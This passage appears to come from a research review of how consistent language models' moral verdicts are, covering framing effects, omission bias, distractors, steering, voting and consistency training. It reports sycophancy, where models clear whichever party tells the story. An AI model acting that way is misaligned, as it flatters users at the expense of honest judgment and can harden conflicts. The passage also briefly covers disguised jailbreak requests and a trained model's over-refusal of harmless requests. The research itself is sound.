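A related objection is that "approve" and "oppose" are not exact opposites. Someone with mixed feelings about an act could sincerely say they neither approve of it nor oppose it, and Sonnet's "no" to both questions might express the same ambivalence. Huang offers three pieces of evidence against this. When models could answer in their own words, they committed to one course 97.5% of the time. The pull towards "no" largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no" under the same two verbs, which ambivalence would not explain. And GPT-5.4-mini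 had a word pull of only −0.03, although it was near the midpoint on almost as many dilemmas as Sonnet 4.5.

This defends the finding about Sonnet well but helps less with Luna, whose pull persisted with arbitrary labels. Every configuration had at least one pull whose 95% interval excluded zero, and 20 of the 23 still did after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, whose largest pulls were all below 0.06.

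### Close calls, and what reasoning changes

The pulls mostly affected dilemmas on which the model had no strong view. Huang describes this with a formula:

*p*₊ = σ((θ + *m*) / *s*) and *p*₋ = σ((θ − *m*) / *s*)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). Here θ is the model's stance, *m* is the pull of the format, and *s* describes how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other as its stance changes. Suppose *m* = −0.3 and *s* = 0.2. On a dilemma where the model is exactly undecided (θ = 0), *p*₊ is 0.18 and *p*₋ is 0.82, so *b* is −0.64. On a dilemma where it strongly favours the cost-benefit course (θ = 0.8), the probabilities are 0.92 and nearly 1, and *b* is only −0.07. The format pulls equally hard in both cases, but the second model answer hardly moves.

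A model can therefore look robust because few of the test's dilemmas are close for it. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had a small *b* even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close for it, which is good evidence that the format affected it very little. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small *b*, but only three dilemmas were close for it, and in the fitted formula its small *b* results from two sizeable pulls in opposite directions.

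The value of *s* ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though every request used temperature 1, so two models at the same temperature can differ greatly in how sharply a slight leaning turns into a firm verdict. If *s* is small, a slight change in format can reverse a close verdict, as rewording did for the model at temperature 0 in the earlier arithmetic.

When the models reasoned before answering, the largest pulls shrank. Reasoning moved *b* towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. At maximum reasoning effort, all of Opus 5's pulls were small. But at low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 used no reasoning on more than 96% of requests, so an evaluator who turns reasoning on may get no benefit.

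The improvement was also uneven. For Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost removed the pull towards the last answer (from −0.13 to −0.02) but not the pull towards a word. Luna's pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22 as its reasoning effort rose, while its *b* on yes-no questions stayed at about −0.08. GPT-5.4-mini got worse and then partly recovered, with *b* going from +0.01 to +0.19 to +0.11. Madur found that switching on reasoning rarely changed models' majority verdicts, but most of those verdicts were probably too clear-cut for the format to matter.

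### Doing nothing, or just saying no

Omission bias is hard to measure because a model that advises against acting may prefer the outcome of not acting. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by presenting each dilemma in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying badly injured on the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it painlessly is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have him do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop him.

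In the first version of the question, the deer will keep suffering unless someone acts, and in the second it will die unless someone acts. A judge who wants to end its suffering should say "yes" to acting in the first version and "no" in the second, and a judge who wants it to live should give the opposite answers. A judge who says "no" both times accepts whatever would have happened anyway. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias and "yes" both times as action bias. Cheung and colleagues had used the same idea with 13 pairs of questions, and OMIT has 218.

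| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash has one of the lowest rates of omission bias in this table, but it contradicted itself on 29% of dilemmas, mostly by intervening both times. In all three model families Lee and colleagues compared, larger models were less prone to omission bias. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 11% with 70 billion.

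These rates apply to dilemmas chosen for being contentious. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 dilemmas as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept those on which at least two of the characters consistently wanted opposite outcomes. The eight models in their main test showed omission bias on about 30% of these dilemmas, compared with 17% of a random sample from all 657.

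OMIT separates a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome, but it doesn't separate inaction from the word "no". In both versions of every dilemma, "no" means doing nothing. A model with no view about acting but a strong bias towards "no" would get the worst possible score for omission bias. To rule this out, the researchers would need versions in which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

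Comparison with Huang's results suggests that the bias towards "no" varies a lot with the question. For each pair of questions, *b* is the rate of "yes" to both minus the rate of "no" to both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a *b* of −0.17 on OMIT, even though omission bias and a bias towards "no" would both lower it. Huang measured −0.91 for the same model without reasoning. The two studies use different dilemmas and prompts, with Lee and colleagues asking what the model will do and Huang asking whether it approves. A single figure for a model's yes-no bias is therefore weak evidence of how it will answer a differently worded question.

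Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that make the model reason first. Asking it to think step by step cut the average omission bias from 30% to 14%, but raised action bias from 6% to 14%. The share of dilemmas on which models contradicted themselves fell by much less, from 36% to 28%. Asking for a general moral principle before the verdict helped a little less on average, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's omission bias from 49% to 90%.

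The other two prompts increased omission bias. One told the model to give a tentative answer, argue against it, and answer again, and the rate rose to 40%. The other told it to give a tentative answer and then imagine the situation with the default reversed, which is close to what the test measures, and the rate rose to 57%. Lee and colleagues suggest that an uncertain model first prefers inaction and then rationalises that answer. This is plausible, and it fits van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that verdicts changed depending on whether the model explained its reasoning before or after giving them, but the prompts differed in too many ways to confirm it.

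### Whether a settled view lies underneath

The best evidence for a stable stance is that different ways of measuring it agree. Huang asked models to rate how acceptable each course of action was, in 24 versions that varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), which end meant "acceptable", the wording, and which course the question was about. The stance θ is the average rating of the cost-benefit course minus that of the alternative, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Switching between equivalent versions typically changed θ by about 0.14 on its range from −1 to 1, much less than the yes-no format changed some models' answers.

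Huang also let models answer in their own words, and had other models classify the 23,035 answers. Two classifiers from different model families agreed on 99.3% of them, and disagreed only about whether the model had committed to a course of action. For each configuration, the stance in these free answers was compared across the dilemmas with the graded ratings and with *z*, the stance from balanced yes-no questions. The median correlation was 0.87 for both.

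A yes-no question can give a misleading reading of a view that the model expresses fairly consistently elsewhere. The correlation is weaker evidence of that consistency than it looks, because it mainly reflects the order in which the models rank the 18 dilemmas, some of which are easy for a given model. Two measures could put the clear cases at the same ends of the scale and still disagree about several close ones, where a single answer is least reliable. All three measures are also averages over many versions of a question, so they show what a model tends to say, not necessarily what it will say to a person, who usually asks only once.

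The dilemmas are familiar too, so they may have been in the models' training data. A model can also change without being renamed. Between two rounds of data collection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing to answer the vet dilemmas it had answered before.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason for doubt by testing whether a model's choices fit any ranking at all. If a model judges that wounding civilians is worse than destroying a temple, and that destroying a temple is worse than destroying an ally's tank, it should also judge that wounding civilians is worse than destroying the tank. This property is called transitivity, and a judge whose choices violate it cannot be picking the worse act from a single scale of wrongness.

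The experiment used seven principles, including fairness, loyalty, sanctity and two kinds of care (for people's bodies and for their feelings). Each question described violations of two principles and asked which was morally worse, so a full set had 21 comparisons. There were six sets, ranging from the most to the least severe violations. Five models answered each set twice, with the two options in opposite orders, giving 60 sets of choices. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly from the models, so the results did not depend on random sampling.

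Of the 60 sets, 36 met the weakest of three standards, which requires only that the more probable choice in every pair follow one ranking. Eight met the strictest, which requires the model to follow the ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. Thirteen met the third, which allows a model to draw on several transitive rankings, as a person might feel differently on different days.

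Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 pairs of sets. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with the same result in both orders in three of its six pairs. In one of Grok's sets, reversing the order moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad. In 8 of the 30 pairs, the model's choices fitted a ranking in one order but not in the other.

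The figure of 26 out of 30 makes the models look less consistent than they were, because one changed choice among 21 is enough to alter a ranking. If each choice had an independent 9% chance of changing, all 21 would stay the same in about 14% of pairs (0.91²¹), close to the 4 in 30 observed. Reversing the options flipped 14.3% of one model's verdicts in the earlier MoralChoice test, so the new result may reflect an ordinary amount of order sensitivity. The models were also far from choosing at random, since random choices would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 sets (5,040 possible rankings of seven principles, out of about 2.1 million ways to answer 21 questions).

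When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices across all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a ranking. The four rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people had placed them in an earlier study. Yet for three of the models, the ranking from the averages did not match the choices in any individual set, so the averages alone would give a misleading picture of how those models judge.

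This objection could also apply to Huang's stance, which is another average over many versions of a question. I don't think it defeats that measure, because Huang compared averages from separate kinds of question, and I would not expect a mere artefact to agree with free-text answers to the same dilemma. Wasson and colleagues pooled violations of different severity, so their average also mixes questions that may deserve different answers. They recorded choices made before any reasoning, and reasoning reduced several of the pulls that Huang measured. Whether it would also make the rankings more stable is untested.

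Wasson and colleagues note that people's moral choices have passed transitivity tests but also reverse when wording or order changes. They consider it unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in people. Cheung and colleagues' comparison is evidence that they are larger in models for yes-no questions, at least for models from 2024. It doesn't show whether this is also true of order effects, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman found to be large even among philosophers.

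The evidence supports attributing a moral stance to a model mainly on dilemmas where it leans clearly one way. On these, the format rarely matters, and the model's stance predicts its answers in other formats. On close calls, the model may have only a slight leaning, which the word "no" or an option's place in the list can easily outweigh. People were also inconsistent on close calls, but the last word of the question did not determine their usual answer.

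A model's stance can be stable but unusual. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash gave the cost-benefit course a score of +0.99, while the other leading models averaged −0.67. Huang checked Gemini's raw answers and found that it argued for the course before rating it and also chose it in free text, so the models really did disagree, though each was consistent.

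## Effects of mood, added context and the user's side on model verdicts

Tiredness or disgust can affect a human judge's verdict even when it has nothing to do with the case. Apart from random sampling, a language model's verdicts change between conversations only because the text it receives changes. That text often contains more than the dilemma. People describe their day before asking for advice, paste in earlier messages, and tell the story from their own side. Some of this is clearly irrelevant to the verdict, and some may be relevant.

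### An unpleasant story before the dilemma

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether emotional material changes a model's moral verdicts. They took 30 short texts and 30 images from databases that psychologists had rated for emotional tone, with ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant items in each set. In one unpleasant text, "you" are waiting for a friend at a station when a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve. In a neutral one, you untangle your hair after a party. The researchers left out extreme stories, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty.

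The texts came before dilemmas from three benchmarks: MoralChoice, 500 everyday situations from the judgments collected for Delphi, and 250 conflicts from the Reddit forum. In the MoralChoice test, one option followed a common moral rule, such as "do not kill", and the other broke it. The researchers read the model's probabilities directly and calculated

rule-following = *p*(follows) / (*p*(follows) + *p*(breaks))

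They averaged this over both orders of the options. The table shows the results for clear-cut scenarios, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run.

| Model | No text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
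| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of over 30%, comes from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its rule-following fell by 29.7 percentage points after unpleasant texts, but it also fell by 20.5 points after neutral texts and 21.5 points after pleasant ones, so only about 9 points of the fall came from the unpleasantness. The texts averaged 941 characters, while a MoralChoice scenario is about a sentence long. This model seems to handle easy questions badly when any long, unrelated passage comes first.

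There is better evidence of something like a mood in Qwen. Neutral texts hardly changed its answers, but unpleasant ones lowered its rule-following by 12.7 points compared with neutral ones. For GPT-4.1 the difference was 0.9 points. On ambiguous dilemmas the unpleasant texts had smaller average effects, at most 5.5 points compared with neutral texts, though verdicts that moved in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

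The results were less consistent when the models judged other people's behaviour. Qwen's probability of calling an everyday action wrong rose from 12% with no text to 17% after neutral texts and 33% after unpleasant ones. GPT-4.1's probability rose more after neutral texts (from 29% to 35%) than after unpleasant ones (to 33%). On the Reddit conflicts, Shaw and colleagues emphasise that unpleasant texts made models more likely to say that everyone was at fault, by up to 7 percentage points. But Qwen's probability of blaming the narrator alone changed much more, falling from 49% with no text to 22% after neutral texts and 12% after unpleasant ones. A bad mood does not obviously explain this leniency. None of GPT-4.1's shifts from its no-text answers on these conflicts was statistically significant.

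Imitation training may explain part of the effect. It averages out a person's mood when the prompt has no sign of it, but these texts include one. When Qwen reasoned before answering, it wrote that a bad experience with a roommate "might influence their decision", so it was predicting what a person would do rather than judging what they should do. Shaw and colleagues suggest that writers often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour. Models could then learn the effect from stories even if real moods hardly affect moral judgment, which the human evidence on disgust suggests may be the case.

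Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context cut Qwen's fall in rule-following from 11.9 points to 1.8, but Llama's fall grew slightly, from 29.7 points to 31.1. Reasoning, which was tested only on Qwen, reduced its fall from 7.4 points to 1.2 on a smaller set of 50 scenarios.

GPT-4.1's small shifts suggest that larger models are fairly resistant, but it was the only large model in the study. Among the models with up to 4 billion parameters, there was no steady trend with size. Unpleasant texts reduced how often the 1-billion-parameter Gemma followed the rule by 13.7 points, and the 4-billion one by 1.7. The smallest Gemma's rate didn't fall, but it was only 49% to begin with, which is close to chance. In Llama, the larger model was affected more, with a drop of 29.7 points for the 3-billion version and 3 for the 1-billion version.

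The researchers did not test large models with reasoning, long conversations in which unpleasant material builds up, or several texts at once. They tried the images on only two small models, and no kind of image changed average rule-following by more than about 2.2 points.

Irrelevant text can produce noise or bias, depending on how it reaches the model. If every user brings a different story, verdicts on the same dilemma will vary between users. If a company puts the same irrelevant paragraph at the start of every conversation, the paragraph will shift the average verdict in one direction. Running the same prompt repeatedly does not reveal either problem.

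### Details that may be relevant

Few people would say that a drunk man at a station should affect whether you help an injured pedestrian, but other details are harder to dismiss as irrelevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) adds details known to sway people's judgments to 302 ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages your family.

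They put these versions to 22 models, the newest from late 2025. Each model answered every version 60 times, in three question formats and with the options in both orders. The effect of a detail is

shift = *p*(breaks the rule, with the detail) − *p*(breaks the rule, without it)

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Strict models shifted about as much as lenient ones. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek shifted more.

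Sauter and Schirmer did not test irrelevant edits, so their study can't show how much of a 10-point shift comes from the added detail and how much from changing the text at all. The distractor study is a rough check because it used ambiguous dilemmas from the same benchmark. Its neutral stories changed average rule-following by only 1 to 4 points, and increased it in three of the four models. Most of the shift towards breaking rules is therefore probably a response to the content of the details.

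Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person one version of each dilemma. The table compares the average shifts for people and models. The models' figures combine the published averages for open and closed models on the 108 dilemmas that had all three added details.

| Added detail | People | Average of 22 models |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 8.3 points | 10.5 points |
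| Suffering | 10.5 points | 6.4 points |
| Family ties | 12.2 points | 5.3 points |

People's verdicts shifted most on family ties, and models' verdicts shifted most on consequences. A larger survey could easily change the human ranking, since the 95% interval is 5 to 19 points for family ties and 4 to 13 for consequences. Most respondents were Europeans under 35, and they were told to go with their gut feeling, which may favour family and suffering over calculation. The results for people and models were also averaged over different sets of dilemmas.

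A model can agree with people about the original dilemmas and still respond differently to added details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human preference on half of the 20 original dilemmas, but the size of its shifts in response to family ties had almost no correlation with people's (0.09). With 20 dilemmas, any correlation below about 0.45 could be chance.

### Deciding which details count

Turning these shifts into a consistency score requires a moral judgment about whether the details should matter. Suppose model A would kill the gang leader in 40 of 100 such dilemmas when the hostages are strangers and in 52 when they are family, while model B would do so in the same 40 both times. If family ties are irrelevant, A changed at least 12 verdicts for no good reason and B is perfectly consistent. If family ties are relevant, B may be failing to adjust for a detail that should affect its verdicts.

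People disagree about that premise. Many think that a parent may break a rule to save their own child, while a strict utilitarian gives a stranger's child the same weight. The answer can also depend on the judge's role, since almost nobody would let a surgeon favor his own brother when deciding who gets a kidney. The hostages are presumably terrified in every version, so the recording of their screams makes their suffering more vivid without adding much information. That looks like a framing effect, but someone could reply that it makes the judge take seriously what was true all along. The sentence about consequences repeats what the original already implies, that killing the leader would save the hostages, but it also adds new information about his future crimes.

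Shaw and colleagues also had to decide what counts as morally irrelevant. They left out the death of a family member, and they acknowledge that moral irrelevance is highly subjective. Their choices are easy to accept because their stories have so little to do with the dilemmas, but the cases that matter more in practice are more closely related. For example, a user might mention that the person they lied to had lied to them the year before, and people will disagree about whether that is an excuse.

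Sauter and Schirmer leave open whether developers should make a model refuse to answer moral dilemmas, apply rules rigidly, or weigh circumstances roughly as people do. The rigid model would probably score best on most consistency tests, but it isn't neutral, because it treats family ties and suffering as insufficient reasons to break a rule.

Their last experiment shows that developers may be able to adjust a model's sensitivity once they have decided what it should be. At each layer of its calculation, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers recorded the activations for a dilemma with and without an added detail, and subtracted one from the other. They then averaged these differences over many dilemmas, giving more weight to those in which the detail had made the model readier to break the rule. The result is a direction,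 *s*, which they added to the activations, *h*, while the model was answering:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *s*

They rescaled *h*′ to the original length of *h*. On 32 dilemmas not used in the averaging, positive values of *α* increased the effect of the added details. Negative values reduced it to zero and, when large enough, reversed it. The intervention lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 percentage points.

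This result from a single small model is promising, but it may not isolate sensitivity to context. The averaging favoured cases in which the model became more willing to break a rule, so *s* may partly represent a general tendency to break rules. Subtracting that tendency would also shrink the measured shift, because the steered answers are compared with unsteered answers to the original dilemma. The model would then look less sensitive to family ties when it had only become stricter about rules.

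### Siding with whoever tells the story

Who is at fault should not depend on which party is asking. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ELEPHANT benchmark to measure it in personal advice, where there is often no right answer to check against. On Reddit posts whose narrator the forum had blamed, eight models cleared the narrator 42% of the time on average. This measure uses the forum's verdict as the standard, but a model can disagree with it for reasons other than flattery.

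A later version of ELEPHANT avoids much of this difficulty by telling the same conflict from each side. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner first, and in the other version the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for a much-needed night with her coworkers. The moral sycophancy score is the share of conflicts in which the model tells both narrators that they are not at fault. *FIGS* (2026) argues that ELEPHANT's other scores, which rate a single reply, also count warmth as sycophancy, while the paired test more directly measures whether the model sides with the user.

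Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 such pairs to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both through each model's consumer app and through the programming interface (API) that developers use. DeepSeek sided with both narrators in 82.3% of the pairs through the API and 43.0% in the app.

Random variation cannot produce rates this high. Suppose a model has a settled view of which party is at fault, and departs from it at random with probability *e* each time it answers. It clears both narrators only if it sticks to its view when the innocent party asks and departs from it when the guilty party does, which happens with probability

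(1 − *e*) · *e*

Random departures would make the model clear both narrators at most 25% of the time, and that only if its verdicts were coin tosses. They would also make it blame both narrators exactly as often as it cleared both. A rate of 82%, or even 43%, therefore requires a bias towards the narrator.

Klem and Peters put each pair to each model three times in the apps, and the result was the same all three times for 91.4% of the pairs. They also tested the API at temperature 0 for the three models that allowed that setting, and their conclusions about the differences between app and API did not change.

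Asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes verdicts steadier but can make this bias worse. Suppose a model clears whoever is asking 80% of the time. If each side asks once, the model contradicts itself by clearing both in 64% of conflicts (0.80²). If each side asks five times and takes the majority verdict, the model clears each side 94% of the time and both in 89% of conflicts.

Two weaknesses of the paired test make its rates harder to interpret as flattery. The models could only say that the narrator was or was not at fault, so a judge who thought neither party had done anything wrong would clear both and look sycophantic. The two tellings also differ in more than the narrator, as when the mother's night out becomes "much-needed", so a judge who believes each account could clear both parties without wanting to please them. The bias still isn't noise, because leniency and trust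 in the narrator also push verdicts in one direction every time.

ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 points higher in the app than through the API, whereas DeepSeek's was 39.3 points lower. Apps usually add hidden instructions about tone and behaviour, but Klem and Peters could not determine which feature was responsible. They suggest that DeepSeek's app may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, though this seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since the same company's API version had a far higher rate. They also cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which tested models mainly through APIs, so published rates may be poor guides to what most users see.

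Cheng and colleagues trace part of the problem to the data that developers use in later training. They found that datasets of people's preferences between replies implicitly reward socially sycophantic behaviour. Reasoning may reduce such behaviour. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week course project by Wang, found less moral sycophancy in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, though one model is limited evidence.

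Sycophantic verdicts also affect the people who receive them. The Decoder describes experiments in which participants who read sycophantic replies became 25 to 62% more convinced that they were in the right. When participants wrote to the other party in their conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after non-sycophantic replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones. If both parties consult the same sycophantic model, each may become less willing to apologise.

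## Methods for making model verdicts more consistent

### Averaging several answers

The simplest way to make a model's verdicts more consistent is to ask the same question several times and combine the answers, for example by majority vote. Voting helps less when the answers share the same errors, and it can strengthen a bias, such as siding with whoever tells the story.

Suppose a model scores how wrong an act is from 0 to 10. Let σ² be the variance of a single score over all the ways of asking the question, and let ρ be the correlation between two scores from the same batch. The average of *k* scores then has variance

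σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

This holds because each score's deviation has a part that the whole batch shares, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging *k* scores divides the variance of the separate parts by *k* but leaves the shared variance unchanged. With σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.25, the shared variance is 1 and the separate variance is 3. Averaging four answers lowers the total variance from 4 to 1.75, which is most of the possible reduction. Averaging sixteen lowers it to about 1.19, and no number of answers can bring it below 1.

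If someone sends an identical prompt 16 times, its wording and the order of the options affect all 16 answers in the same way, so averaging the answers can reduce only the noise from random sampling. Rewording the question each time makes the effect of the wording vary, so averaging can reduce that effect too. The table assumes that wording accounts for all of the shared variance of 1, that sampling accounts for the remaining variance of 3, and that each new wording has an independent effect.

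| Sixteen answers from | Variance from wording | Variance from sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, 16 runs | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| Four wordings, 4 runs each | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Sixteen wordings, 1 run each | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Every row uses the same number of requests, so anyone who plans to ask 16 times should use 16 wordings. Option order is easier to handle, since two options have only two orders. If a model leans towards whichever option comes first, asking in both orders cancels the lean, provided it is equally strong in each. The balanced yes-no questions use the same idea to separate a model's stance from its bias towards a word. Free-text verdicts avoid the options altogether.

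Averaging verdicts across rewordings of a case removes only part of the framing effect, because the rewordings usually share some of the framing. Sixteen paraphrases of a Reddit post all tell the narrator's side, so the average keeps any bias towards the narrator in full. The average also depends on which versions are included. An equal mix of "lives saved" and "lives lost" versions gives a verdict halfway between the two, which is worse than the fair version's verdict if one wording is fair and the other misleading.

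When verdicts are yes-or-no, the result can depend on whether votes are counted within each wording or across all of them. In the earlier example, where a model answers "wrong" 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another, voting within each wording gives opposite verdicts, while voting across both gives a tie. The tie is more useful because it shows that the model has no settled view.

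Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested voting on non-moral tasks that already had human ratings. In one task, three models each judged three times whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. The table gives their accuracy against the human labels, weighting consistent and inconsistent summaries equally so that guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
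|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Majority votes beat the average single run by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Switching off sampling, so that each model gave the same answer every time, lowered accuracy slightly, but by no more than the normal variation between runs. A model without sampling therefore probably does about as well as one ordinary run and misses the gain from voting.

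Always choosing the most probable output works like a vote when a model gives a one-word answer. When the model reasons first, this method chooses the most probable token at each step, and the resulting chain of reasoning can end in a verdict that most of the model's sampled chains would not reach. Making a model's output repeatable therefore doesn't guarantee that it gives its most common verdict.

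Voting also helped much less than it would have if the runs had made independent mistakes. In that case, a vote of three would have raised Qwen's accuracy from 79% to about 89%, but it reached only 80.6%. Most of Qwen's mistakes must have recurred from run to run, which makes them bias, so more runs would not have helped much.

The human ratings were an unreliable standard too. On a different set of summaries, rated by both experts and paid online workers, the two groups barely agreed, scoring at most 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that almost nobody checks whether human raters agree with themselves, although that would show how much consistency we should expect from a model.

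### Training a model to ignore a cue

Asking 16 times takes 16 times as much compute for every new question. Training can make a single answer more consistent. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train models to ignore cues such as a user's stated preference for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

They start with pairs of prompts: a clean question, and the same question with the cue added. In output training, the model first answers the clean question. The researchers then train it to give that same answer when the cue is present, with the usual penalty of −ln(*p*) for each token. In activation training, they leave the answers alone and work on the model's activations. The penalty is the average of

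‖*h*(with cue) − *h*₀(clean)‖²

where *h* is the activation at a given layer and position, and *h*₀ comes from the model before training. They calculate it only over the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share. Whereas activation steering adds a fixed direction while the model is answering, this changes the model permanently.

Neither method needs an answer key, because the model supplies its own targets, but any flaws in those targets carry over. If a model calls an act wrong 70% of the time when asked plainly, output training pushes it towards 70% when the cue is present. This removes the effect of the cue but keeps the sampling noise and any bias in the plain answer.

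Irpan and colleagues tested the models on factual multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and measured how often the models avoided it. A model that ignored the user would still sometimes choose the suggested answer by mistake. The last column gives an estimate of the highest score such a model could reach, assuming its mistakes on the clean test are spread evenly across the three wrong options.

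| Model | Before training | Output training | Activation training | Estimated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 97% |

The better method for each model closed between 30% and 55% of the gap to the estimated maximum, so training helped substantially, but suggested answers still influenced every model. The estimated maximum seems about right, because when the researchers replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations on the prompt with those from the clean question, it avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time.

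The training did little harm to accuracy on clean questions. Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 89.1% with output training and 87.8% with activation training, and Gemma 2 27B's rose slightly. But using old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo as targets reduced Gemini's accuracy to 66.4% and made it more likely to follow the user's suggestion. The targets need to come from the model being trained, or from one that is about as good.

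All of this assumes that the model answers well when the cue is absent. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make a model consistently unsafe. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, they therefore kept only the requests that the model had refused without the disguise. A developer working on moral verdicts can filter the answers given without the cue in this way only in cases so clear that the model probably gets them right already.

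The jailbreak experiment also shows that a model may learn to ignore too much. After output training, Gemini fulfilled 2.9% of disguised harmful requests on one test, down from 67.8%, but it also answered only 73.1% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests on another, down from 98.1%. The researchers expect adding harmless requests to the training would fix this. A model trained to disregard a narrator's self-justification might similarly start to disregard valid excuses.

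The developer also has to decide which version of a moral question is the clean one. Deleting "I don't think I did anything wrong here" from a story is easy. The quarrel between the teenager and the mother who went out for drinks is harder to clean, because a neutral account would have to settle whether her night out was "much-needed". Pairing a dilemma about strangers with the same dilemma about the judge's own family would train the model to treat family ties as irrelevant, a moral position many people reject. When two prompts describe the same facts, one as lives saved and the other as lives lost, the method would copy the verdict from whichever one the developer labelled clean.

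### Rewarding good arguments

A developer might hope to avoid these choices by training a model to reason well about moral questions in general, expecting better arguments to lead to better verdicts. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study, tested this idea with Gemma-4 4B, a small open model.

The researchers had a larger model extract dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* and translate each one into logical statements. A program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty in the dilemma but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The check removed stories with an easy compromise, but it could not determine which duty mattered more.

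The small model then argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, writing eight arguments each time. It also judged the arguments, comparing every pair in both orders, for a total of 56 comparisons per set of eight. If swapping the order reversed its preference, the pair counted as a tie. A formula converted each argument's wins and ties into a score and subtracted a penalty if the argument was longer than the others. Training then made an argument more or less likely according to how its score compared with the average of the other seven. For example, if one argument scored 1.2 and the others averaged 0.4, training made similar arguments more likely, with a weight of 0.8.

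The judge was reasonably good at recognising strong arguments. When it compared two arguments written by people, it preferred the same one whichever came first about two thirds of the time. On those pairs, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time, rising to 93.3% where the human ratings of the two arguments were furthest apart.

The researchers tested the trained model on MoralChoice, on the ELEPHANT advice posts, and on a set of fables for which the model had to pick the right moral from five options. They also tried putting four example answers in the original model's prompt instead of training it. Some examples were random, and others were chosen to show the desired behaviour, such as not siding with the user.

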